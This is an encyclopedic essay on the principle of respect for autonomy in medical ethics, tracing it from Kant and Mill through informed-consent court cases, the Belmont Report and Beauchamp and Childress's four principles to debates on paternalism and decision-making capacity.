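# Respect for autonomy: the principle from medical ethics and its use in evaluating language technology

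## Where the principle comes from

Respect for autonomy is the principle that people are entitled to make their own decisions, and that others should not override, deceive or manipulate them without a strong reason. Autonomy, or self-rule, is the ability to deliberate about one's own goals and act on that deliberation. Most people encounter the principle in medicine as informed consent, which is permission given voluntarily, with the relevant information and the mental capacity to use it, before treatment or an experiment.

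Respect for autonomy often conflicts with beneficence, the principle of doing good for others. Suppose a doctor is sure that an operation would help, but the patient refuses it. Operating anyway, or hiding a risk so that the patient will agree, would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Medicine was openly paternalistic for most of its history. Respect for autonomy in its present form is only about half a century old, though the ideas behind it are much older.

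### Self-rule, from cities to persons

The Greek word *autonomia* combines *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and it described cities, only rarely people. A city had autonomy when its citizens lived under their own laws and took no orders from an outside power. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, the two American bioethicists who did most to spread the modern principle, still compare the autonomous individual to an independent government that manages its own territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes this comparison.

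Immanuel Kant applied the idea of autonomy to the individual's will. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he called the will autonomous when it follows a law that it gives itself and that could hold for every rational being. People who act from appetite, or from fear of someone else's displeasure, are directed by something other than reason, so choosing for oneself is not enough for autonomy. Smith explains in *Principled effects* that, on theories that descend from Kant, a decision must meet a moral standard to count as autonomous.

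In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or pressure against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. He held that the person's own good is not reason enough, and wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill was a utilitarian, someone who judges acts and rules by their effects on well-being, and he defended this sovereignty partly on the grounds that people generally know their own good better than outsiders do and care about it more.

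Kant was concerned with the law that the will follows and Mill with who is entitled to interfere, so they would view someone who gambles away their own savings differently. Kant would see a will governed by a craving. Mill would let friends argue and plead with the gambler but not use force. Writers on medical ethics regularly cite Kant's command to treat people as ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant tied respect to what a person could rationally consent to, not to what they had in fact agreed to. A patient's actual consent or refusal matters far more on Mill's view, and the principle that doctors now learn is mostly his, even when they attribute it to Kant.

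### Doctors who knew best

For a long time, none of this affected medicine. The Hippocratic treatise *Decorum* advises physicians to "conceal most things from the patient" and to reveal nothing about the patient's present or future condition. (The line is often misattributed to the Hippocratic Oath.) Plato thought the physician's authority so obvious that he used it to attack democracy. He argued that expertise entitles people to rule, so those who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as the sick go to a doctor. Anyone who rejects this reasoning in medicine has to explain why one layperson should be able to overrule a roomful of specialists.

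Doctors usually excused concealment as kindness, saying that bad news frightens patients and may lead them to refuse treatment that would help them. They were still giving that reason under oath in the twentieth century, and courts were the first to begin rejecting it.

In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach disorder. The house physician found a lump, and Schloendorff agreed to an examination under ether. By her own account, she repeatedly told the staff not to operate. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene developed in her left arm, and she lost several fingers. Her case reached the New York Court of Appeals, where Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) that any sane adult is entitled to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without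 consent commits an assault. Cardozo made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and cannot be asked in time.

Lawyers have quoted that sentence ever since, although Schloendorff lost her case against the hospital. Cardozo held that the doctors were responsible for the wrong and that the hospital was not liable, because they were not its servants. The rule about consent was not new, and Cardozo cited earlier decisions from Illinois and Minnesota in support of it. The LSU Law Center distinguishes the consent he required from informed consent as lawyers now understand it. Under his rule, a surgeon needed the patient's consent but had no duty to explain the risks.

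After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The 1947 judgment included ten rules for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The Code became a model for later ones, including the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964.

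The phrase "informed consent" entered American case law in 1957, ten years after Nuremberg, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had cramping pains in his legs, and his surgeon suspected a blocked aorta. In January 1954, doctors at Stanford injected a contrast fluid into the aorta to find the block on an X-ray. Salgo woke the next morning permanently paralysed in both legs. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the dangers. Justice Bray of the California Court of Appeal wrote that physicians are liable if they withhold facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and that they may not play down known dangers to get a patient to agree.

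Bray then qualified the duty to disclose. Reciting every remote risk might scare an anxious patient away from a fairly safe operation, so doctors could use discretion, "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". Bray did not explain how a doctor could both disclose fully and use discretion. The ruling also didn't help Salgo's side much in the short run. The judges reversed the award of $213,355 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on a separate point, about when jurors may infer negligence from an injury alone. Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, describe the young doctrine as judges' "groping efforts" to work out what doctors owed their patients, which seems fair. The phrase may not have been an American invention, since French courts seem to have been using "free and informed consent" before 1957, according to Lytvynenko (2021).

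*Salgo* left open who decides how much information is enough. That question came to court in the case of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with severe back pain. In February 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on Canterbury's spine. Spence put the risk of paralysis from such operations at about one percent and did not mention it. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later the lower half of his body was paralysed. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence defended his silence with much the same reason doctors had long given for concealment. He testified that telling patients about the risk would have been bad medicine, because it might deter them from surgery they needed and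 upset them enough to spoil the result.

Most American courts would have asked whether doctors in the area customarily disclosed such a risk. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that test. The judges doubted that any such custom existed, and suspected that doctors who testified to one were only giving their own opinions. More fundamentally, they objected that a test based on custom leaves the decision about disclosure to doctors. Judge Robinson wrote that respect for the patient's self-determination "demands a standard set by law for physicians". Doctors had to disclose what was reasonable in the circumstances, and a jury could find that they had disclosed too little even if all their colleagues withheld the same information. The court sent the case back for a new trial without deciding whether the operation or the fall had caused the paralysis.

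In July 1972, American newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had been observing the course of untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932. The researchers had told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". When an effective treatment became generally available in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it from the men to avoid interrupting the study. The Public Health Service had continued the study for twenty-five years after the Nuremberg Code was issued in 1947.

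### The Belmont Report

Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974. The Act created the eleven-member National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, whose tasks included identifying the basic ethical principles that should govern such research. The commissioners asked several philosophers and theologians for papers. One of them, LeRoy Walters, told the US Department of Health and Human Services that these papers were the background to what followed. In February 1976 the commissioners met for four days at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center in Maryland. They had considered as many as seven principles and settled on three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

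The Commission agreed on the names of its three principles before it agreed on what they meant. Beauchamp, then a young philosopher at Georgetown University, wrote the report and described the work in a 2004 oral history interview, HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*. He asked the staff director, Michael Yesley, what the principles meant. Yesley was not sure, and was not sure that the Commission knew either; it was Beauchamp's job to find out. Beauchamp assumed he got the task because he was the newest arrival and nobody else wanted it. The commissioners found his drafts too philosophical for the people who would have to use them, and told him to remove the references to philosophers such as Kant and Mill. After almost two years of cutting, Beauchamp spent a day going through every word with the commissioner Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The government published the report in the Federal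 Register on 18 April 1979.

The Tuskegee study led to the creation of the Commission that wrote the Belmont Report, but it shaped the Commission's reasoning less than histories often suggest. Beauchamp remembered the study as "a big red flag that we all knew was there", but did not think it had helped the commissioners much in deciding what researchers might do with children or prisoners. He gave more weight to the civil rights movement and its concern with the rights of individuals. The Belmont Report discusses Tuskegee under justice, as a case of placing the burdens of research on poor and powerless people, rather than under respect for persons, where a modern reader would probably look first.

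The commissioners wrote that respect for persons requires researchers to treat individuals as autonomous agents and to protect people whose autonomy is diminished. They defined an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on that deliberation. Respecting such a person means giving weight to their considered opinions and choices and not obstructing their actions unless those actions are "clearly detrimental to others". The commissioners kept this limit from Mill but no longer named him. They also wrote that it is disrespectful to reject a person's considered judgments, deny them the freedom to act on those judgments, or withhold the information they need to form one, in each case "when there are no compelling reasons to do so". The Hippocratic writer had recommended concealment as good manners.

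The second requirement covers people who cannot fully decide for themselves because they are immature or ill, or because their circumstances severely restrict their liberty. How much protection they should have depends on the risk of harm and the likely benefit, and others should periodically reconsider the judgment that someone lacks autonomy. The commissioners admitted that the two requirements can conflict, and gave prisoners as their example. Respect seems to require that prisoners have the same chance to volunteer as anyone else, yet prison life may subtly coerce them into research they would otherwise refuse. The commissioners called this a dilemma and did not resolve it.

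Beauchamp had argued at the time that it was a mistake to put both requirements under one heading, because protecting people from harm is a matter of beneficence. In the interview he called the Commission's first principle "a kind of mishmash". His complaint is sound, at least for anyone who has to apply the principle. If respect for a person can mean either deferring to them or shielding them, a researcher cannot decide which to do by appealing to respect.

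The commissioners based the duty to obtain informed consent on respect for persons. They divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and proposed a higher standard for information than the judges in *Canterbury* had. They rejected professional custom as the standard because research addresses questions on which there is no common understanding yet. They thought that what a reasonable patient would want to know was probably too little, since research subjects take on risks that may bring them no benefit. They suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide whether to take part.

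### Four principles for people who disagree

While he was drafting the report, Beauchamp was also writing a textbook with Childress, a colleague at Georgetown's Kennedy Institute of Ethics. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* also came out in 1979. It extended the approach from research to all of medicine. The Commission had three principles, and the book had four: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (the duty not to inflict harm), beneficence and justice. The book also separated respect for autonomy from duties of protection, as Beauchamp had wanted the Commission to do.

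Beauchamp and Childress held different moral theories. *In Memoriam*, Childress and Kahn's tribute to Beauchamp, who died in February 2025, describes a yearly course for doctors, scientists and policy makers in which the two lectured as opponents. Beauchamp was a rule utilitarian, who held that the right rules are those with the best consequences if people generally follow them. Childress was a rule deontologist, who held that some rules bind whatever the consequences. But they kept arriving at the same principles. Both would condemn lying to a patient about a diagnosis, for example, Beauchamp because a general practice of lying destroys the trust that medicine depends on, and Childress because the lie wrongs the patient even if nobody ever finds out. A hospital ethics committee can therefore use the rule without deciding which theory justifies it.

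Most books on medical ethics at the time were anthologies arranged by problem, with a chapter on abortion, another on euthanasia, and little to connect them. Beauchamp and Childress filled this practical gap with what Smith calls a mid-level theory, more general than a judgment about one case and less general than utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. In later editions they grounded the principles in what they call the common morality, the norms that all morally serious people share whatever their culture.

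The four principles have no fixed order of priority, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree about a particular patient. Critics have raised this problem for decades. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who coined the name "principlism" for the approach, objected that it borrows from rival theories without a system for relating the parts. Raanan Gillon, who introduced the four principles to British doctors through a series of articles in the *British Medical Journal*, wanted respect for autonomy to be "first among equals". Beauchamp and Childress declined to rank it, and they still defend the same four principles in the ninth edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (2026). In practice, autonomy has tended to come first anyway. Beauchamp conceded this about research in the HHS interview, saying that a study cannot go ahead without adequate consent, so researchers must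 satisfy respect for persons before they weigh anything else.

The framework also seems to have reached the English courts. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether doctors must honour a woman's refusal of blood after a car accident, when her mother may have pressed her to refuse. The judges looked for capacity, sufficient information and freedom from outside control, three conditions that no earlier English case had combined. Smith suggests that the framework reached them through the legal scholar Ian Kennedy, whose 1988 book set out the same conditions and, in the same chapter, cited Beauchamp and Childress, who had discussed them at length. This is plausible but unproven, because the judges cited neither Kennedy nor Beauchamp and Childress.

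British law on disclosure took longer to change. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland, on 1 October 1999. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, and for them a vaginal delivery carries a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. This happened during Montgomery's delivery, and her son was born with serious disabilities. The obstetrician had not told her about the risk because, according to the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, most women who heard of it would choose a caesarean, which the obstetrician thought was not in their interests. Spence had given a similar reason for not disclosing a risk about a tenth as large.

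In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the patient and departed from a 1985 House of Lords decision that had largely left disclosure to medical opinion. According to a summary by the Professional Negligence Bar Association, what a doctor ought to discuss with a patient became a question of patient autonomy, for judges rather than medical experts to settle. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in a treatment they recommend, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person facing the same decision would probably think it important, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

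## What respecting autonomy requires, and when it may be overridden

The ruling in *Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose material risks, but a patient who has heard everything may still choose an option that everyone else involved thinks is worse. A defender of respect for autonomy has to explain why the doctor should go along with that choice, and when the doctor need not.

### A good and a right

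The word "autonomy" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the ability to deliberate about goals and act accordingly, which is what the Belmont commissioners had in mind. It can mean part of a good life, as when parents try to raise children who think and act for themselves because they believe the children will be better off. And it can mean the basis of certain rights, such as the right to decide what other people may do to one's body. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) distinguish the second and third meanings and point out that bioethicists often mix the two when they discuss respect.

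As a good, autonomy is one ingredient of well-being among several, and more of it is not always better. Some people are so intent on staying independent that they can't enjoy relationships that involve relying on someone. Autonomy is also a right, which gives everyone whose ability passes a certain threshold the same authority over their own life. DeGrazia and Millum call this authority personal sovereignty, and nobody loses it by using it badly. They quote the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg: "There must be a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". Feinberg thought that without such a right, the idea of self-rule starts to lose its meaning.

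Suppose a patient has refused an operation after one clear explanation and does not want to hear another. A doctor who values autonomy as a good has a reason to explain again, since a better-informed decision would probably serve the patient better, but a doctor who sees autonomy as sovereignty has a reason to stop explaining.

### Leaving people alone and helping them decide

*The principle of respect for autonomy*, an article on the daily work of cancer doctors and molecular biologists, lists two obligations that Beauchamp and Childress find in the principle. The negative obligation is not to place controlling constraints on people's autonomous actions. The positive obligation is to disclose information, make sure people understand it and act voluntarily, and support their decision-making.

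The positive obligation looks a lot like beneficence. Gillon (1994), in *Medical ethics*, makes a similar point about "empowerment", which means helping patients take more control of their health. Some people had proposed it as a new moral duty, and Gillon replied that it only combines beneficence with respect for autonomy.

DeGrazia and Millum's account lets us distinguish respecting a patient's rights from helping the patient decide well. A surgeon needs valid consent to operate, and consent is not valid if the surgeon has withheld something the patient needed to know. Telling the patient is therefore part of not violating the patient's rights, and Spence failed to respect his patient when he did not mention the risk of paralysis. Helping the patient reach a *good* decision is a further service, which doctors owe only within limits, as they do other kinds of help. A doctor who is too busy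 to teach a patient how to read medical statistics has at most been unhelpful.

This division also accounts for patients who do not want to hear a bad prognosis or choose between treatments. Gillon holds that going along with their wishes shows as much respect as informing patients who do want to know. If respect required doctors to foster decision-making in everyone, it would be disrespectful to grant a patient's wish not to know or decide.

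Attempts to foster decisions can conflict with the negative obligation. Several national health services now promote shared decision making, in which doctor and patient exchange information and, in some versions, must agree on the final choice. Lewis (2019) argues in *Getting Obligations Right* that if the patient has already chosen autonomously, a doctor who overrules that choice to satisfy such a procedure fails to respect the patient's autonomy.

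### From principle to rule

Respect for autonomy is more concrete than the best-known test in Kant's ethics. Kant told people to act only on a maxim, meaning the personal rule behind an action, that they could also will as a universal law. A doctor's maxim might be to hide a risk whenever the truth could lead a patient to refuse the best treatment. This maxim fails the test because, if every doctor followed it, patients would stop trusting doctors' reassurances and hiding risks would no longer work. But the result depends on how the doctor words the maxim. A doctor who hides only tiny risks, and only from very anxious patients, could perhaps will that everyone do the same without destroying the trust the practice needs.

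Someone applying respect for autonomy asks whose decision it is, whether that person knew what was at stake, and whether anyone controlled or deceived them. Hinkley (2012), in *Two rival understandings of autonomy, paternalism, and bioethical principlism*, objects that Beauchamp and Childress draw on Kant's authority while protecting choices that Kant would have called heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous. That is a fair criticism of the principle's philosophical origins, but a doctor can follow the principle without Kant's support.

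The principle is too general to settle many practical questions. Gillon derives from it the duties to get consent, keep confidences, avoid deceit and even be on time for appointments, because an appointment is a kind of mutual promise. A doctor can't work out from these duties alone whether to mention a one percent risk of paralysis. That requires what bioethicists call specification, which Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, defines as making a general norm more definite, so that it can guide action, while keeping its original moral commitments. The *Montgomery* rule on material risks is a specification in this sense, though a judge must still decide what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. Someone could accept the principle and still specify it differently, as most American courts did before *Canterbury*.

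### When other reasons win

Both camps in these debates agree that respect for autonomy can be outweighed by other considerations. Gillon and many others call the principle "prima facie", a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross, meaning that it is binding unless it conflicts with another moral principle. DeGrazia and Millum prefer to call violations of autonomy "pro tanto" wrongs, because "prima facie" can suggest that the wrong was only apparent. A pro tanto wrong still counts against an act even when a weightier consideration justifies it.

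The justification needed to override a right depends on what the right protects. DeGrazia and Millum think that governments may sometimes make people disclose personal information, but that no actual situation justifies torture. They apply the same reasoning to researchers who want to reuse what participants gave for one study in another that the original consent did not cover. If the participants are easy to reach, the researchers should ask them. If asking is impossible or very burdensome, the new study must be valuable enough to outweigh the wrong of proceeding without consent, and a more serious violation requires a more valuable study. The researchers must also interfere with the participants' rights as little as the science allows.

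Harm to other people is the least controversial ground for overriding a choice. A hospital may insist that a patient with active tuberculosis stay in isolation, even if the patient objects. Beauchamp and Childress also allow doctors to breach a patient's confidence to warn an innocent person in danger. Gillon includes this limit in the principle itself, which requires respect for each person's autonomy only as far as this is compatible with equal respect for the autonomy of everyone affected.

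DeGrazia and Millum do not accept Mill's view that only harm to others can justify interference. They think a government may ban exploitative wages even if the workers who accept them are no worse off than they would be without the job. Not every risk to others justifies interference, either. Parents may take their children on car trips despite the small risk that the children will be seriously injured, because a ban would restrict the parents' freedom too much.

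### Blood, an organ and a mistake

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that their religion forbids blood transfusions. In the case Gillon put to fellow bioethicists in 2003, a competent adult Witness is bleeding heavily from an ulcer and refuses the transfusion that offers the best chance of survival. Beneficence seems to favour giving the blood, but respect for autonomy counts against it.

Gillon argued that the two principles agree. *Applying the four principles* (Macklin, 2003) sets out the reasoning. The patient believes that accepting blood means losing eternal salvation, which matters more to a believer than a few more years on earth. By the patient's own values, therefore, refusing does more good than harm.

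Macklin finds this compelling but shows that it depends on the facts. Suppose the patient is an American with four children and a wife with no job skills. If he dies, the family will have no health insurance, and his life insurance will support them for a year or two at most. The refusal might then do more harm than good. Macklin also imagines Witnesses so angry about forced transfusions that they stop going to doctors, although that harm is surely a reason to honour refusals. Macklin still gives priority to the patient's own assessment, because doctors owe more to their patients than to anyone else the decision affects.

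Whether the principles agree also depends on the patient's theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some Jehovah's Witnesses believe only that they must refuse blood, not that a forced transfusion would send them to hell. A doctor who overpowered such a patient might save their life without harming them spiritually, but would still clearly violate informed consent. Anyone who thinks the doctor would be acting wrongly cannot object on the grounds of the patient's welfare, and the obvious alternative is personal sovereignty.

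It matters that the refusal is really the patient's own. Beauchamp thinks that a Jehovah's Witness who has autonomously chosen the authority of a religious institution has a reasonable basis for refusing blood. But Macklin reports anecdotes of Witnesses who refuse firmly in front of relatives and a church elder, then accept blood when they can talk to a doctor alone. Others say "against my will" when the hospital goes to court, but actually accept the transfusion. Talking to patients privately doesn't override their refusal, and it may reveal what they want.

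The case is different when Jehovah's Witness parents refuse a blood transfusion for their two-year-old, because the child has no beliefs about salvation for the doctor to respect. Macklin thinks doctors are right to overrule the parents, and Beauchamp thinks doctors are morally required to.

A patient who needs a transplant might demand the next available organ, ahead of everyone else on the waiting list. This demand may be as informed and deliberate as the Witness's refusal, but the hospital can justifiably turn it down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, wanting something autonomously does not create a right to it. The transplant patient is asking for an organ that others have a better claim to, while the Witness is asking other people not to interfere with the Witness's own body.

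A defender of autonomy can reply that the principle only ever covered matters within a person's own domain. Some philosophers then object that the right over that domain is a sufficient explanation, so there is no need to mention autonomy. This objection seems to go too far. A two-year-old's body is also the child's own, but adults make decisions about it because the child is unable to. Autonomy is still needed to determine who may exercise the right, even if the scope of the right must be settled in some other way.

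The hardest of these cases for the principle is a simple misunderstanding. Suppose a competent adult refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability because they have misunderstood the medical facts, and there is no time to explain them. The refusal is uninformed, so it is not an autonomous choice. If doctors only had to respect autonomous choices, they would be allowed to strap the patient to the bed and operate, but medical practice forbids this.

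The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several responses from philosophers. Julian Savulescu has argued that force can be legitimate in somewhat similar cases because it goes against a mere desire, not a rational one. Others accept the practice but justify it differently, arguing that a person's "no" to an intrusion on their body can be binding even when they could not give a valid "yes". David Enoch suggests that autonomy here just means having the final say over a certain domain, informed or not. This protects the mistaken patient, but autonomy defined this way can't be used to explain why a person's body falls inside the domain and the transplant list falls outside.

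A patient's mistaken belief is no easier to deal with when there is plenty of time. DeGrazia and Millum discuss a case described by the bioethicist Jodi Halpern. Ms G, a 56-year-old with diabetes and kidney failure, had just had a second leg amputation when her husband told her he was leaving her for another woman. She was certain that nobody would ever love her again and refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive. She had been equally depressed after the first amputation and had recovered to lead a fulfilling life.

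DeGrazia and Millum would first ask whether her belief is clearly unwarranted, and whether it is a belief at all or a way of saying how lonely she feels. They would then have several people try to change her mind, which they regard as caring rather than objectionable paternalism. If she still holds a plainly false belief, they admit they have no ready answer. Respecting autonomy is supposed to let people live by their own values, and she cannot do that if she is fundamentally wrong about her situation. But if false beliefs made people incompetent, many adults who invest in the stock market would lose the right to manage their own pensions.

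### Weak and strong paternalism

Whether Ms G is competent matters so much because it determines what kind of paternalism her doctors would be practising. Weak (or soft) paternalism is interference, for a person's own sake, with someone who is not competent to make the decision. Strong (or hard) paternalism is interference with the voluntary and informed choice of someone who is. Weak paternalism needs only the justification that it serves the person's interests, including their interest in choosing for themselves. Strong paternalism violates a right and faces a much higher bar. (Some writers use "weak" and "strong" for another contrast, between helping people reach their own goals and replacing those goals with better ones.)

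Doctors often do not know whether the choice they would be overriding is autonomous. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a middle-aged man who asks a dentist to take out his wisdom teeth without an anaesthetic. He may not realise what an extraction involves, or he may place a very high value on genuine experiences. The dentist can delay the operation to find out without being paternalistic in any troubling way, since a person fails to respect an autonomous choice only if they have good reason to think there is one.

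Dax Cowart's doctors had less excuse for overriding their patient's wishes. A propane explosion blinded Cowart, left him without the use of his hands and severely burned two-thirds of his body. He repeatedly told the doctors to stop treatment and let him die. A psychiatrist found him competent to decide, but they continued treatment that caused him extreme pain. Many years later Cowart no longer wanted to die, but he still maintained that they should have let him. His later life is some evidence that treatment was good for him, but it doesn't show that the decision belonged to the doctors. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that the doctors should have respected his refusal.

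They explain what was wrong with such treatment by drawing on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who holds that paternalists substitute their own judgment or action for someone else's in matters that the other person legitimately controls. On this account, paternalism need not aim at the person's own good, so someone who hides a friend's cigarettes to spare the friend's wife grief is still paternalistic towards the friend.

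The philosopher Sarah Conly defends strong paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues from psychological research that people reason badly in predictable ways, for example by giving too little weight to the future. Many smokers want a long and healthy life more than they want to smoke, but they smoke anyway, so Conly would ban cigarettes. She supports such laws only if they serve people's own long-term goals, they work, their benefits exceed their costs, and no other measure would do the job more efficiently. She denies that such laws are disrespectful, because they treat people as the imperfect reasoners they are.

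The natural reply is Feinberg's right to decide foolishly. Evidence that people choose badly weakens the argument that leaving them alone promotes their welfare, but it weakens their claim to sovereignty only if sovereignty depends on choosing well, which Feinberg denied. Conly can ask why anyone should value a right to defeat their own aims. That is a good question about cigarettes, because most smokers probably do have the aim that Conly attributes to them. It has much less force against the Witness, who is pursuing an aim that the doctor does not share. Beauchamp and Childress wrote in 2019 that strong paternalism had perhaps been the hardest subject for them to agree on, and that they had "tiptoed" through it.

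### Does autonomy come first?

Gillon argues that autonomy should be "first among equals" because the other principles presuppose it. Azétsop and Rennie (2010), in *Principlism, medical individualism, and health promotion in resource-poor countries*, summarise his argument in order to attack it. In his view, doctors cannot do good to autonomous people without respecting their view of what is good for them, including their refusals. Justice requires respect both for people who reject the help others offer and for those whose resources it would use. Gillon adds that morality of any sort is possible only because people can think for themselves and act on their conclusions.

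This shows that autonomy bears on every other principle, but not that it should come first among them, as Gillon argues. A doctor has to know what the tuberculosis patient wants in order to treat that patient well, but may still confine the patient against their wishes.

Azétsop and Rennie object mainly that a bioethics focused on autonomy and consent forms has little to offer on the pressing moral questions in poor countries, which are about who gets care at all. Patients there often reach the clinic only after their families have held a long discussion and collected the money. Patient and family want the medicine, and they want to get back to work before they lose more earnings. Azétsop and Rennie also think the emphasis on choice suits a commercial medicine that treats patients as customers and regards those who cannot pay as merely unlucky.

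Beauchamp and Childress reply that critics have misread them. They say that, in the abstract, respect for autonomy has the same weight as the other principles, and that they have always accepted quarantine and other limits on individual choice. This describes their theory correctly, but it doesn't answer a complaint about practice. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* (2024), a plan for teaching ethics to heart specialists, treats it as fact that autonomy has become dominant in Western medicine, although the four principles were meant to be equal.

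The lack of a ranking may have contributed to this. Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, argues that nobody can weigh principles against each other without some theory of what is good and bad for people, which Beauchamp and Childress do not supply. A hospital committee without such a theory will find it much easier to determine what the patient said than what would be best for them.

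The South African bioethicist Kevin Behrens has called for a revised set of principles that gives relationships and community a central place (*Towards an indigenous African bioethics*, 2013). In a later article, he proposed returning from "respect for autonomy" to "respect for persons", the Belmont Report's term. On many African accounts, decisions about one's body and life are "not to be taken by individuals acting alone", but together with family and community (quoted in BioEdge, *More Ubuntu, less autonomy, says South African bioethicist*). Behrens thinks that people in individualist societies would recognise this too if they were honest about how they make important decisions.

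BioEdge raises the obvious difficulty of defining a person. If infants count, it is not clear why chimpanzees and dolphins do not. Behrens distinguishes persons with agency, whose self-determination others should respect, from persons without agency, whom others should protect. This partly answers Beauchamp's old complaint that the Belmont principle was a mishmash of deference and protection, because the two duties are now owed to different people. The distinction does not settle how to treat someone like Ms G, when nobody can agree which group she belongs to.

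Defenders of autonomy can also accept much of what Behrens says about families. A patient may leave a decision to relatives, just as they may leave it to the doctor, and a doctor who goes along with this respects the patient's autonomy. Azétsop and Rennie would answer that this still puts the individual before the community, since people acquire their values from a community rather than choosing them in private.

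The disagreement matters in practice when a competent adult wants to go against the family. Jecker (2022), in *African Ethics, Respect for Persons, and Moral Dissent*, distinguishes a strong strand of African communitarianism from a moderate one. If relatives are entitled only to take part in the discussion, a doctor who follows Behrens and a doctor who follows Gillon will usually give the same treatment. If relatives can overrule the patient, the patient no longer has the right that Cardozo recognised in *Schloendorff*.

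## When a choice counts as autonomous

Whether Ms G's doctors should have accepted her refusal of dialysis depends largely on whether her choice was autonomous. Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice autonomous, so a real patient's choice can count as autonomous under one account but not another.

### Three conditions

On the usual analysis in bioethics, people choose autonomously if they act intentionally, with understanding, and without influences that control what they do. This analysis comes from Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), and a version of it appears in the chapter *Respect for Autonomy* in Beauchamp and Childress's textbook.

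An act is intentional if it matches the person's own idea of what they are doing. Someone who signs a consent form believing it is a receipt has not intentionally consented. People can intend things they would rather not do, so a patient who dreads chemotherapy can still choose it intentionally. Understanding means knowing the facts that matter to the decision and grasping what they imply. Controlling influences include coercion and some kinds of manipulation. Beauchamp and Childress also count internal states such as mental illness and drug addiction. Walker (2008) points out in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* that Faden and Beauchamp had not included these states.

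An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. A patient can understand an operation well or badly, and a threat can be mild or terrifying, so choices can be more or less autonomous. Beauchamp and Childress require only "substantial" understanding and freedom from control, because people rarely, if ever, decide with complete knowledge and no outside influence. If doctors had to respect only fully autonomous choices, they could ignore almost every patient's choices. The threshold depends on the decision, so agreeing to surgery calls for a different standard from choosing a university. Beauchamp and Childress admit that the line may look arbitrary, but doctors need one because they must either operate or not.

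These conditions apply to individual choices rather than to people. Someone who runs their own life well may sign a consent form without reading it. They might have authorised the doctor to decide, but they have not authorised the particular operation, because they do not know what it involves. Conversely, a patient whom a court has declared incompetent may still autonomously choose meals, make phone calls and even refuse a drug.

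The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin objects that autonomy is a feature of a whole life, because it would be odd for people to keep switching between being autonomous and not. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, does not find this odd. A doctor might explain one procedure properly and rush through the next, so the patient would consent autonomously only to the first.

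### Who is able to decide

Decision-making capacity, which many writers call competence, is the ability to make a particular decision well enough to have the right to make it. A patient either meets this threshold for a given decision or doesn't. If the patient meets it, doctors need the patient's own decision. If not, they may turn to a relative or ask a court to appoint a guardian.

Most bioethicists judge capacity one decision at a time, whereas the law traditionally presumed that people who could not manage their property were also unable to vote, marry or make medical decisions. Someone who struggles with finances may still be able to decide whether to join a medical study, and in some illnesses capacity comes and goes from hour to hour. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum justify judging each decision separately by pointing out that some are harder than others. Choosing what to wear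 takes less planning than deciding about retirement, so a person may have the capacity for the first but not the second. At the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, assessors therefore ask prospective research participants about the risks, benefits and purpose of the specific study.

Doctors presume that adults have capacity and usually assess it only when a decision is complex and risky, or when the patient rejects their advice. Beauchamp and Childress list seven standards that people have used to judge someone incompetent. The most lenient disqualifies only patients who cannot express a choice. Others disqualify patients who cannot understand their situation or the relevant information, who cannot give a reason or a rational reason, or whose reasons do not concern risks and benefits. The strictest disqualifies anyone who cannot reach a reasonable decision, which comes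 close to letting doctors treat disagreement as incapacity.

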